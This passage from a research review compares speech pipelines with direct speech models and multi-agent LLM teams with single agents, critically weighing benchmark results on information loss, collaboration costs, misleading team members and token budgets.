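On emotion and sarcasm, the kappa between Ultravox and its pipeline fell to 0.52 and 0.55. That is what the hypothesis predicts if Ultravox uses some of the sound, but its accuracy was no better for it:

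| System | Emotion (seven choices) | Sarcasm (two choices) |
|---|---|---|
| Large Whisper + Qwen2.5-7B | 51.8% | 60.0% |
| Ultravox | 39.8% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 30.2% | 61.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.9% | 68.1% |

Billa's table puts Phi-4-Multimodal one point ahead of the pipeline on sarcasm, or about seven of the 690 clips, although he writes that every open-weight speech model did worse than the pipelines on these tasks. Gemini's eight-point lead on sarcasm is the best sign in his data that hearing the voice helped, but nobody can tell how much of that lead came from a better language model, because Gemini has no matching pipeline. The table's pipeline also uses a different language model from the three open-weight systems, so their low scores on emotion partly reflect that difference, a confound Billa warns about.

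### What noise and erasure revealed

Billa then added a babble of voices to the recordings. At 0 decibels, where the babble is as loud as the speaker, the pipeline with large Whisper lost 0.5 to 4.2 points across the word-based tasks. The speech language models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on sentiment and commonsense questions. On sentiment, Gemini led that pipeline by 2.0 points in clean audio but trailed it by 5.6 points in the noise. Whisper's training on 680,000 hours of varied recordings may explain this result more than any advantage of having a transcript.

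Billa also tested two of the models, Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, with a method called LEACE. It removes the directions in a model's internal activations that a linear classifier could use to predict a given property. Removing 159 directions that carry information about the words reduced both models' accuracy to between 0 and 0.3 percent on every task. Removing 159 random directions lowered Ultravox's accuracy on news topics only from 82.9 to 78.9 percent. Billa concludes that the models depend on an internal representation of text.

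The collapse to zero only weakly supports that conclusion. Sentiment has two possible answers, so guessing would be right about half the time, and a score of zero suggests that the damaged model could no longer give a valid answer. Billa applied the erasure both while the model was listening and while it was writing its answer, so the test doesn't separate the effects on each. Random erasure wasn't always harmless either, since it cut Ultravox's accuracy on emotion from 40.8 to 18.9 percent.

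Billa decoded the words that Ultravox's last layer seemed to represent and gave them to a separate copy of its language model. On news topics, this copy's answers agreed with Ultravox's slightly more than the Whisper pipeline's did (0.943 against 0.933). On sentiment and commonsense questions, the copy's kappas with Ultravox were only 0.14 and 0.25. The decoded words were good enough to identify a topic but lost details such as negations, so they can't be everything that Ultravox uses.

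Pitch and loudness were still detectable in the last layers of both models, but erasing them lowered Ultravox's scores by only 3.1 points on emotion and 4.0 on sarcasm. Billa infers that the models keep acoustic information but barely use it, and he attributes this more to their training than to their architecture. He suggests training on pairs of recordings with the same words spoken in different tones. If he is right, the acoustic surplus is an upper limit on what a better speech model could gain, and current models gain much less.

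### Where direct models do better

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-guided Evidence Grounding for Spoken Question Answering*, tested the first step of answering a spoken question, finding the written passages that contain the answer. Their pipelines transcribed the question with Whisper and then ranked the passages with a text model. They also gave the spoken question and the passages directly to a model built on Qwen2-Audio and used its attention weights to find the relevant passages.

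The direct model scored 80.02 on F1, which combines the share of chosen passages that were right with the share of right passages that were chosen. It took 238 milliseconds, while the most accurate pipeline scored 79.14 and took 625 milliseconds.

The lead in accuracy is small and depends on special training. Yang and colleagues trained the direct model to pick passages from the same question collections they used in the tests, and without that training it scored 43.49. The questions were also synthetic speech, so the test gives little evidence about real voices.

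The advantage was larger for names in Arabic speech. In *CV-18 NER*, Saidi, Elleuch and Bougares (2026) tested how well systems find and label people, places, dates and 18 other kinds of item. The best pipeline had an error rate of 51.3 percent and the best direct model 37.0 percent, counting wrong, missing and added labels as a percentage of the true number of labels. When the words inside each label also had to be right, the rates were 50.2 and 38.0 percent.

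Saidi and colleagues' direct models still write a transcript, with the labels inside it, so the gain comes from learning to transcribe and label together. Part of the gain may also arise because the researchers trained the pipeline's labelling models on accurate transcripts, without recognition errors.

Joint training was also unreliable. Both 600-million-parameter versions of one model produced almost nothing usable, while the 300-million-parameter version had the lowest label error rate. In the pipelines, better transcripts didn't always lead to better labels. The recogniser with the lowest word error rate, 15.1 percent, led to more labelling errors than a Whisper model with a rate of 22.0 percent.

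Spoken language models take the idea furthest by learning a language from recordings alone, so they could work for languages that have no written form. Earlier models needed up to 10,000 times as much data as text models to reach similar linguistic skill. *GSLM2* (Higuchi, Fizycki and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of this gap to how models convert sound into units. Developers usually take the units from one layer of an audio encoder, although some layers capture the sounds of words better and others capture meaning better. GSLM2 takes units from six layers at once.

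With up to 6 million hours of speech, GSLM2 narrowed the gap to roughly a factor of 100. It also outperformed most earlier speech models, including several that had started from a text model, on telling real words from invented ones, grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, and fitting from random story endings. Higuchi and colleagues also trained GSLM2 on 60,000 hours of audiobooks and a text model on the transcripts of the same recordings. GSLM2 chose the fitting story ending 84.5 percent of the time and the text model 89.2 percent, while the two scored about the same on grammar (71.8 and 71.5 percent). This is progress for speech-only learning, but Higuchi and colleagues didn't compare GSLM2 with pipelines that use a transcript, and they note that it doesn't explicitly preserve prosody, the rhythm and intonation of speech.

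### How quickly voice assistants answer

A voice assistant built as a pipeline needs a speech recogniser, a language model and a speech synthesiser. ChatGPT's earlier voice mode was a pipeline of this kind. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024, it said this voice mode had taken an average of 2.8 seconds to respond with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. GPT-4o, a single network for text, images and sound, could respond in as little as 232 milliseconds and averaged 320 milliseconds, which OpenAI compared to human response times in conversation.

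These figures don't isolate the effect of merging the components, though they are often used as evidence for it. The old pipeline became 2.6 seconds slower just from switching its language model to GPT-4, so much of the delay came from how slowly that model ran. GPT-4o was a faster model as well as a merged one. A pipeline can also overlap its stages. The recogniser can work while the user is talking, and the synthesiser can begin speaking when the first sentence of the answer is ready.

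Yang and colleagues timed a more recent pipeline, though only for choosing passages and not for a full spoken reply. With the large Whisper model, replacing the smallest ranking model with one of 8 billion parameters added 26 milliseconds. Replacing the small Whisper with the large one added 194 milliseconds and improved the score by less than one point. A pipeline with the small Whisper and the largest ranking model scored 78.29 in 431 milliseconds, so choosing components sensibly recovers about half of the direct model's speed advantage. Billa says that pipelines respond faster than speech language models when the words alone are enough, but his results include no timings.

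The results in *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026) favour single networks for spoken output. Qwen3-Omni, a speech language model, scored 0.880 on COMET for translations into English, against 0.861 for a two-stage pipeline and 0.852 for a three-stage one. For translations out of English, Qwen3-Omni scored 4.32 on an automatic measure of how natural speech sounds and an older direct model scored 3.65, while the pipelines scored 2.66 and 2.41. The systems used different language models and voices, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from skipping the transcript. A pipeline's synthesiser is clearly at a disadvantage, though, because it receives only the translated text and has no information about how the speaker said it.

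## How much context survives a handoff between language models, and where is it lost?

A speech recogniser always passes on a transcript, but a language model can write almost anything for the next model. How much context is lost therefore depends on what the first model includes and how the second uses it.

In the bug-report example, the planner and the executor could break payroll in three ways. The planner could leave the warning about the date reader out of its plan. It could include the warning, but the executor could change the date reader anyway. Or the planner could write that nothing else uses the date reader, which is false, and the executor could act on that. The payroll test fails in the same way each time, but a longer plan would fix only the first problem. The final score is therefore little help in deciding what to fix, unless the experiment also checks whether facts were missing,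 unused or wrong.

### Small summarizers and large readers

In a common design, a small model summarizes long documents and a larger model answers questions from the summaries alone. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) tested this design on company filings, research papers and synthetic patient records, among other texts. On the patient records, enlarging a Qwen summarizer from 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters raised accuracy by 60 percent. Enlarging the answering model, a Llama, from 70 billion to 405 billion parameters raised accuracy by at most 12 percent on the patient records and 1 percent on the company filings.

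The two gains were measured from different starting points. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reads medical records poorly, while answering models had already stopped improving much somewhere between 8 and 70 billion. A tiny answering model would presumably have improved a lot with more parameters too. But the result fits the data processing inequality, since even a very strong answering model can't recover what the summary left out.

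Good summaries lost little. With summarizers of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the system scored four percentage points higher than GPT-4o did when it read the complete patient records, and on the filings it reached 97 percent of GPT-4o's accuracy. These summarizers had an advantage that a planner often lacks, because they were given the question before they wrote. The models exchanged only one message, so the answering model had no way to get anything the summary had missed.

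He and colleagues sorted the errors caused by the summary, rather than by the answering model, into three kinds. The summary contained a wrong answer in 36.3 percent of these cases, contained no answer in 33.3 percent, and left out details that the answer required in 30.4 percent. So nearly two thirds of the errors came from missing information.

### Estimating what a summary keeps

Accuracy depends on which questions the testers ask. He and colleagues wanted a measure of summary quality that didn't, so they estimated the mutual information between a document X and its summary Z. An exact calculation would need the probability of the summary averaged over every possible document. Their estimator uses a sample of N documents instead:

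estimate = average of log [ p(Z | its own document) / average over all N documents of p(Z | document) ]

Suppose there are four patient records, and a summary of one has a relative probability of 8 given its own record, 4 given each of two similar records, and 0 given the fourth. Dividing 8 by the average of 4 gives 2, so the summary scores log₂ 2, or one bit. A summary such as "The patient has seen a doctor", which is equally probable given any of the four records, scores zero. If a summary could only have come from its own record, the average would be 2 and the ratio 4, so it would score two bits.

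Two bits is also the most that any summary can score with four records. The summary's own document is one of the N in the average, so the ratio can't exceed N and the estimate can't exceed log N. With 20 records, the ceiling is about 4.3 bits, although each record contains far more information. The estimate therefore measures how well a summary distinguishes its document from the others in the sample. A summary that gave only the patient's name and date of birth could reach the ceiling without answering any medical question. Larger summarizers reached it on the patient records, and even a 3-billion-parameter model reached it on the company filings. He and colleagues saw summaries reach the ceiling mostly when the documents differed greatly, which makes them easy to tell apart.

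The estimate also measures how much of the document is preserved, not whether the details needed for the right answer are. A plan could preserve much of a bug report but omit the payroll warning. The measure was still a useful guide in practice. When the task was to extract information from web pages, it had a correlation of −0.84 with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

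Dividing the estimate by the number of tokens in the summary gives the information per token, so a 40-token summary that scores 4 bits carries 0.1 bits per token. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen summarizer carried 5.5 times as much information per token as the 1.5-billion one, in summaries 4.6 times shorter. The estimated total information therefore rose by only about a fifth (5.5 / 4.6 ≈ 1.2), and most of the gain per token came from shorter summaries, although the ceiling may have hidden some of the rise in the total. Telling the summarizers to write three, six or nine sentences made little difference to accuracy or to the estimate.

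### What two copies of a model lose by talking

Two models in conversation should be able to repair omissions, since either can ask for what it lacks. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, tested this with 32 kinds of puzzle and 11 models from seven providers. They compared one copy of a model that saw the whole puzzle with two copies that each saw half and could exchange messages before answering. In a maze, for example, each copy saw question marks in the cells that only the other copy could see. The collaboration tax is the single copy's score minus the pair's score, each averaged over 50 runs. It is a practical version of the decentralisation loss in team theory.

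The puzzles were spatial (such as finding a route through a maze), relational (such as questions about family trees), or constraint-based (such as scheduling meetings and seating guests). The order of the losses was the same for all eleven models. The scores below run from 0 to 1. Sun and colleagues calculated the loss for each model and task before averaging, so the last column doesn't exactly match the others.

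| Puzzles | One copy, whole puzzle | One copy, two separate halves | Two copies, half each | Average loss from pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 | 44% |
| Relational | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 | 24% |
| Constraint | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 | 15% |

In the middle condition, a single copy received both halves in the same partial form that the pair saw and had to merge them. It kept 93 percent of its score on spatial puzzles and 97 percent on the others. One model could therefore merge the halves easily, and at least 80 percent of the loss appeared only when two copies had to merge them by conversation. Scores probably fell most on spatial puzzles because one misaligned step spoils the rest of a route, and the copies may count rows from different corners.

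Sun and colleagues report that the loss from working in pairs falls steadily as models become more capable. Their chart appears to sort the models by average loss, which would make the decline look smoother than it is, but individual models' scores support the trend. The weakest models lost about half their score. GPT-5 scored 0.994 alone and 0.932 as a pair, a loss of 6 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 8 percent. On constraint puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly better as pairs, which is possible because a real model, unlike an ideal solver, can make poor use of a puzzle it sees in full.

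Three pairings of a strong model with a weak one, GPT-4.1 nano, performed closer to the strong model's level. Two copies of GPT-5 scored 0.93 and two copies of GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.35, for a midpoint of 0.64. GPT-5 paired with GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.71 or 0.76, depending on which model spoke first.

### Four places where conversations fail

Sun and colleagues collected 700 descriptions of failed conversations, grouped them, and found that the failures clustered at four stages:

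- In grounding, each claim should come from something that one of the agents can see. In a street-map puzzle, one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 swapped rows and columns when listing its walls. Its partner never questioned the list, and the false walls shaped the agreed route.
- In querying, an agent should ask its partner for a specific missing fact. Two copies of GPT-4o mini spent seven turns announcing clues to a logic puzzle without asking for any, and got one of twelve entries right.
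- In integration, somebody should write out the combined facts before proposing an answer. Two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed on the first step through a maze and then stopped.
- In re-derivation, the partner should work through the answer again. In another maze, a copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro drew a combined map with a wall in one cell, sent the route through that cell, and ended the conversation in the same message.

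An automatic judge checked every conversation for these four behaviours, and its labels agreed moderately to substantially with those of human experts. Two thirds of the failed conversations lacked at least two of the behaviours, while about 13 percent had all four. Successful pairs showed all four more often, but that doesn't prove that the behaviours cause success, since better models might be more likely both to show them and to succeed.

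The researchers therefore added four instructions to the prompt, telling agents to cite a source for every number, ask a specific question in their second message, write out the combined facts before proposing an answer, and let the partner recompute the answer before finishing. These instructions recovered 38 percent of the loss, with a margin of error of 14 points. They recovered 27 percent on spatial puzzles and about half on constraint puzzles, where the margin of error was more than 30 points. Without the instruction to recompute, the overall recovery fell to about 10 percent. The figures aren't entirely consistent. The main results show an average gain of 0.079 in the pairs' score, while a later analysis of dialogue length shows 0.037. Still, a few sentences in a prompt can't give a model a new reasoning ability, so some of the loss must come from how the agents converse.

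### From two agents to a hundred

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, ran similar tests with up to 100 agents. In each of 30 programming-style tasks, every agent held an equal share of the data. In first-level tasks, such as finding the largest number, one agent can collect everybody's partial results. In second-level tasks, such as computing running totals, agents mainly need results from their neighbours. In third-level tasks, such as sorting a long list, any agent may need data from any other.

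The researchers also gave all the data to a single model and calculated what share of its success the team lost. Their table of these losses covers GPT-OSS-120B, one of the three open models they tested:

| Level | One model, data for 2 | Two agents | Share lost | One model, data for 50 | Fifty agents | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting results | 96.7% | 82.0% | 15% | 33.3% | 18.0% | 46% |
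| Neighbours | 90.0% | 62.0% | 31% | 30.0% | 6.0% | 80% |
| Everyone to everyone | 80.0% | 41.0% | 49% | 26.7% | 0.0% | 100% |

The total amount of data grew with the team, so the single model also did poorly at the larger sizes. The 100 percent loss in the last row is a drop from 26.7 percent to zero. The single model still outperformed the team at every size and level in the table, even with the data for a hundred agents.

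Liu and colleagues required every agent to submit the complete answer, though one correct answer would be enough in most applications. Part of the measured loss may therefore come from sending the finished answer back to every agent, which a practical team could skip.

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents gather the facts but fail to combine them. Agents did organize themselves sensibly without instructions. For example, nearly all of them sent their results to one agent when they had to find the largest number. DeepSeek-V3.1 had an average partial score of 88.0 percent on the first level but a success rate of only 62.0 percent, and the researchers attribute this gap to failed reasoning over facts the agents already had. That inference is shaky, because the partial score at this level counts agents whose answers came close to the right one, and an agent that had missed one small share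 of the data could also come close.

Their execution logs are better evidence. They classified about 300 runs, of which half succeeded. In 37.2 percent of the runs, agents submitted an answer before they had heard from enough others. One agent submitted 208 after contacting 28 of the 100 agents, when the right answer was 114. In 29.9 percent, agents submitted different answers from one another. In 28.6 percent, all the data had arrived, according to the logs, but the answer was still wrong, as when a team reported 619 instead of 620. These shares overlap because a run could have several faults. Agents often failed to use facts that had arrived, but they answered too early more often.

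Agents in larger teams also sent fewer messages to each teammate. With DeepSeek-V3.1, each agent sent its partner an average of 2.8 messages in a team of two. In a team of 100, each agent sent an average of 0.14 messages to each teammate, so most agents never heard directly from most of the others.

### Telling missing facts from unused ones

The best-known classification of such failures is MAST, by Mert Cemri and colleagues. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes it as fourteen failure modes in three broad categories: specification issues, such as unclear instructions about an agent's role; misalignment between agents; and verification failures. Omitted and ignored facts would mostly belong under misalignment, and accepting a false claim under verification. The categories help an engineer describe what happened in a conversation, but the same misalignment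 label could cover both a warning that the planner never sent and one that the executor overlooked.

Chu and Shen separate these causes by recording which facts reached the final reader, then giving the same model all the facts directly and comparing its answers. When an answer is wrong, the reader failed to use the needed facts if they arrived, but not if they were lost before reaching it.

Their tests with a small Gemma model show that asking first can fail when the question leaves out necessary information. In the task of looking up an entry in another agent's manual, asking first had always worked for the Qwen models, but Gemma left the requested entry out of its question in 32 of 50 cases. Asking first then gave the right answer in only 35 cases, compared with 37 when the agent with the manual sent as much of it as fitted. In the machine-monitoring task, Gemma also made three invalid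 predictions despite receiving every sensor reading, so the receiving model was at fault there.

An agent may also fail to send or request a fact because it has no indication that the fact matters. Psychologists study this in people using a "hidden profile", a problem in which the information everyone shares favours the wrong option and the facts that individuals hold privately reveal the right one. Li, Naito and Shirado built HiddenBench, a test of this kind for language models. According to *Consilience* (2026), groups built from 15 models often agreed on the wrong answer even when their members together held enough information to find the right one. A model's size or general reasoning ability did not reliably predict whether its groups would pool their facts.

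This seems to contradict the finding that the collaboration tax falls with capability, but the difference may be whether agents can see that they lack information. When an agent has half a maze, the question marks show that it needs its partner. In a hidden profile, every agent already has enough information for a plausible answer, so a capable model may not ask for more. The planner and executor are closer to a hidden profile, since a plan that omits the payroll warning looks complete.

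### When the message is false

Asking more questions doesn't help if the answers are wrong. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn of conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently, and so reach a false consensus. Their report is guidance for organisations that use such systems, and its summary gives no rate for this bias.

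Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Wrong States*, measured how teams of agents cope with a misleading member. They divided the facts of medical cases and disaster reports among several agents, gave one agent plausible but false evidence, and planted false statements in the information all the agents shared. Across seven GPT, Gemini and Qwen models and three test settings, teams answered the immediate question correctly 64.7 percent of the time. They identified the unreliable agent only 14.3 percent of the time, which is no better than random guessing in a team of seven and worse than guessing in a smaller one. The researchers also scored each team's final shared record fact by fact, giving credit for true facts kept and false ones removed, and the average score was 43.1 percent.

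The gap was wide for strong models too. On one set of medical cases, GPT-5 teams answered 86.2 percent of the questions correctly, but identified the misleading source only 10.9 percent of the time and scored 33.2 percent on the shared record. Wan and colleagues attribute the gap to the many questions that don't depend on the false facts, which a team can answer correctly while those facts remain in its record. For example, a disaster-response team may correctly answer a question about the north side of a town but keep a false report about the east side, which misleads whoever asks about the east side next. In a test of this effect, models wrote broader treatment plans from records with leftover errors, and 43 percent of these plans were inconsistent with the plans they wrote from a correct record.

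In two settings of the same study, every agent was reliable and there was no false evidence. Dividing the facts among agents still lowered the score for the shared record by about 34 percent compared with a system that saw all of them, while accuracy on the immediate question fell by only 7 and 12 percent. Each question needs only some of the facts, so tests that grade one answer can miss much of the information loss.

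Wan and colleagues also tried a remedy called ReGround. It looks for conflicts between agents' private evidence, uses the remaining agents' evidence to decide which source to distrust, and then checks each statement in the shared record against the trusted sources. It improved all three measures for every model in every setting. On average, the rate of identifying the unreliable source roughly quadrupled, the score for the shared record rose by 83 percent, and accuracy on the immediate question rose by 18 percent. In the main tests, exactly one agent was misleading, and the method was designed to find one. It also needs agents whose evidence overlaps enough to expose a contradiction, whereas an executor that sees only the planner's five lines has nothing to check them against.

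## Do teams of agents beat one agent that has the same budget?

In most of the tests in the previous section, researchers had divided the facts among the agents in advance, so the agents had to talk and incurred a collaboration tax. Developers more often start with a task that one agent could do alone, and split it because they expect a team to do better. The data processing inequality doesn't settle whether a team will do better, because real models aren't ideal readers and several agents can try several approaches at once.

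### Why unequal budgets mislead

A team usually writes more tokens than one agent, and a model often does better when it writes more before answering, even if it works alone. Unless a comparison accounts for this, the effect of extra computation can look like a benefit of teamwork.

Tran and Kiela's experiments show how a larger token budget can make a team look better than a single agent. They capped the number of thinking tokens, which are the tokens a system spends on intermediate reasoning, excluding prompts and final answers. Averaged over four models and two sets of questions, a team of two debaters with 2,000 thinking tokens answered 40.3 percent of questions correctly, compared with 39.0 percent for one agent with 500 tokens and 42.1 percent for one agent with 2,000.

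In practice the imbalance can be much larger. Anthropic described its own team of research agents in a 2025 post, *How we built our multi-agent research system*. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites the post for a fifteenfold increase in token use, and Tran and Kiela cite it for the argument that much of teams' apparent advantage comes from extra computation.

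A team that doesn't beat a single agent on the same budget can still be worth buying. Matching the budgets shows which design uses tokens more efficiently, but a customer who will pay almost anything for a better answer cares whether a single agent can use the extra tokens at all, and sometimes it can't.

### Multi-hop questions

Tran and Kiela used multi-hop questions, which require several facts in sequence. To say where the spouse of a film's director was born, for example, a model has to identify the director, then the spouse, then the birthplace. The questions came from two collections, FRAMES and MuSiQue, and the models answered them without tools. The models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One agent got the whole thinking budget, or one of five teams divided it:

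- Sequential: a planner lists the steps, a worker does each one and passes on its result, and an aggregator writes the answer.
- Subtasks: a planner splits the question into independent parts, and workers solve them in parallel.
- Roles: two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic all work on the full question.
- Debate: two agents answer, then criticize each other's answers.
- Ensemble: several agents answer separately, and a judge picks one answer.

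The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
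| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

Tran and Kiela conclude that one agent was the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. That exception is partly due to unequal token use. Google treats its thinking budget as a guide, and with a requested budget of 100 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reported use was about 300 tokens for the sequential team and 84 for the single agent. The Qwen and DeepSeek models kept to the cap, and with them the sequential team led by only two points (28.3 percent against 26.3).

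A few other results favour teams. On FRAMES with 500 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.0 percent as a sequential team or a debate and 60.0 percent alone, a gap wider than the margins of error. On MuSiQue with 10,000 tokens, its debate team scored 45.8 percent, while a single agent prompted to think longer scored 43.6. But the debate team's reported thinking token count was three times as high. Some of the printed confidence intervals, including the one for that debate result, don't contain the score they belong to, so differences of two or three points are weak evidence.

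The budgets were also only upper limits. With a cap of 10,000 tokens, a single Qwen agent used an average of 1,462 per MuSiQue question and was right 27.1 percent of the time, while the ensemble used 6,230 and was right 24.5 percent of the time. This strengthens the case for one agent on efficiency, but it also shows that the agent left most of its budget unused. Raising the budget beyond 1,000 tokens barely improved the single agent's average score, but it raised the ensemble's from 33.3 to 42.0 percent. A team can therefore use tokens that one agent would leave unused, although on these questions the extra tokens only brought teams level with the single agent.

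Tran and Kiela also compared the answers of one Gemini 2.5 Flash agent and a sequential team on MuSiQue, question by question, with 1,000 tokens each. Both were right on 265 questions and both wrong on 714. Only the single agent was right on 124, and only the team on 72. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which helped when the single agent had settled on an answer too soon. But the team also drifted from the question. In 23 of the 124 questions that only the team got wrong, the right answer appeared in its reasoning but not in its final answer.

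### When an agent's own notes are damaged

Tran and Kiela's sequential team overtook the single agent in some tests that corrupted the model's own reasoning. Qwen wrote up to 1,000 thinking tokens, software altered them, and Qwen answered from the altered text. When random tokens replaced 30 percent of the originals, the single agent led, 24.3 percent to 21.7 percent. At 70 percent, the team led, 22.5 to 20.0. Blanking out 70 percent of the words gave the team a smaller lead, 23.1 to 22.0. Deleting words or adding irrelevant sentences left the single agent ahead, even at the heaviest setting.

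With undamaged reasoning, the single agent had scored 26.0 percent and the team 22.9 percent, about the same as the team scored in these two tests. The team's lead therefore came almost entirely from the single agent's decline. The team probably held up because each worker writes a short result for the next one, and the software altered only the thinking text. The tests are fairly good evidence about agents that lose track of their own reasoning, but weaker evidence about agents that read long or messy documents, because the researchers didn't corrupt the question or give the models anything long to read.

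### Six kinds of work

Tran and Kiela tested agents without tools, which excludes most of the work developers want agents to do. Kim and colleagues, mainly at Google and MIT, tested agents that could search the web, run programs and see the results. They combined nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with five architectures on six benchmarks. One model was unavailable for two benchmarks, which left 260 configurations.

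One architecture was a single agent. In the independent team, three agents worked separately, and the system joined their outputs without comparing them. In the centralized team, an orchestrator assigned work to three agents and checked the results. In the decentralized team, three agents debated one another. The hybrid team combined an orchestrator with some direct messages between agents.

The table shows the single agent's average score on each benchmark and the relative change in score for the best and worst teams. For example, the rise from 34.9 to 63.1 percent on Finance Agent counts as 80.8 percent.

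| Benchmark | Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Questions for a junior analyst | 34.9% | Centralized, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across websites | 31.8% | Decentralized, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Workbench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | Decentralized, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralized, −19.2% |
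| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

Over all benchmarks and team designs, the average change was −0.3 percent, which describes none of them well.

Kim and colleagues explain the extremes with examples from the agents' records. To craft a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup is instant and every agent can see the inventory. Only the third agent did any necessary work. In Finance Agent, a single agent searched news and company filings one search at a time and covered too little. In the team, separate agents examined regulatory news, filings and the effect on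 operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

The independent team's poor result is weaker evidence about teams in general than it seems, because the team had no vote or judge, so wrong outputs went into the final answer beside the right ones. Most developers who run several agents in parallel would at least choose between their answers.

### Were the budgets equal?

Kim and colleagues say that they matched the total reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per attempt. Other figures in their paper are hard to reconcile with this. The centralized team solved almost the same share of tasks as the single agent (46.3 and 46.6 percent) but had less than a third as much success per thousand tokens, so it would have used about three times as many tokens. The same calculation gives nearly five times as many for the hybrid team. Their appendix allows a single agent ten iterations, but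 allows three agents a combined 27 in a decentralized team and 45 in a centralized one. The number of turns also rose from 7.2 for the single agent to 27.7 for the centralized team and 44.3 for the hybrid team.

The matched figure may leave out some of the tokens used for messages. If so, the teams had more computation than the single agent, which would make their losses on PlanCraft even more striking and may explain part of their gain on Finance Agent.

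### The 45 percent threshold

Kim and colleagues report that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45 percent of the tasks. They fitted a regression that predicts a configuration's score from properties of the model, the task and the team. In this regression, the effect of adding agents is 0.040 on a task of average difficulty, and it shrinks by 0.236 for each standard deviation that the single agent's score rises. The effect reaches zero when the single agent's score is 0.17 standard deviations above average, which the researchers convert to about 45 percent.

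Both estimates are uncertain. The 0.040 is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.487, meaning that an estimate this large would appear about half the time if there were no effect). The −0.236 has a p-value of 0.004, but the 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks, and results on the same tasks aren't independent evidence. When the researchers allowed for this, the p-value rose to 0.105.

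They still call saturation their most robust finding because the term for the single agent's score remains significant on its own (p = 0.004). But that term is positive, which means that teams score well on the tasks where one agent scores well, and this would be true with or without a threshold.

The raw scores give the threshold some support. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the threshold matched 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. GPT-5 nano went from 5 percent alone to 35 percent in two of the teams on SWE-bench, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 70 percent to 55 or lower. The exception was GPT-5, which rose from 65 to 70 percent in a decentralized team. But each score comes from only 20 tasks, so a single task changes it by five points. A single agent that scores low through bad luck leaves a team more room to improve, and one that scores high through good luck leaves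 less, so chance alone would produce some of this pattern. The threshold also fits Workbench poorly, since the decentralized team there improved on a single agent that already scored 62.9 percent.

### What the regression can and can't show

The complete formula has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it accounts for about 37 percent of the variation in scores among configurations left out of the fitting. A much simpler formula that used only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so the measurements of how agents coordinate added about one percentage point. Kim and colleagues' figures also show that the complete formula has the highest, and therefore worst, AIC of the four they compared, although they write that it has the best. AIC is a score that penalizes extra terms.

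The direct coefficients for coordination overhead (p = 0.611) and error amplification (p = 0.658) aren't significant, nor are those for message density, redundancy and efficiency. This is weak evidence that overhead is harmless, because the researchers measured each quantity once per architecture and used that value on every benchmark. The regression therefore had only five values of overhead, each from a different team design.

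They also report that tool-heavy tasks suffer more from coordination. This claim rests on a negative coefficient for the product of efficiency and the number of tools. Taken literally, the coefficient means that more efficient systems do relatively worse when there are many tools, which would count against the single agent, by far the most efficient system. The p-value also rises from 0.002 to 0.205 once the analysis allows for the six benchmarks. This result is a poor basis for choosing a design.

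The formula did better at ranking designs. It picked the best architecture for 87 percent of the configurations held out from fitting, compared with 54 percent for a rule based on the model's ability alone. It did worse on BrowseComp-Plus with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. It predicted that the hybrid team would be best for all three, but a centralized or decentralized team beat the hybrid each time. The best team improved on the single agent by 6.7 percent for GPT-5.2 and by about 40 percent for each Gemini model. The three models had the same general capability score, so that score doesn't determine how much a team will help, though more capable models may need teams less on average.

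### What "17.2 times" measures

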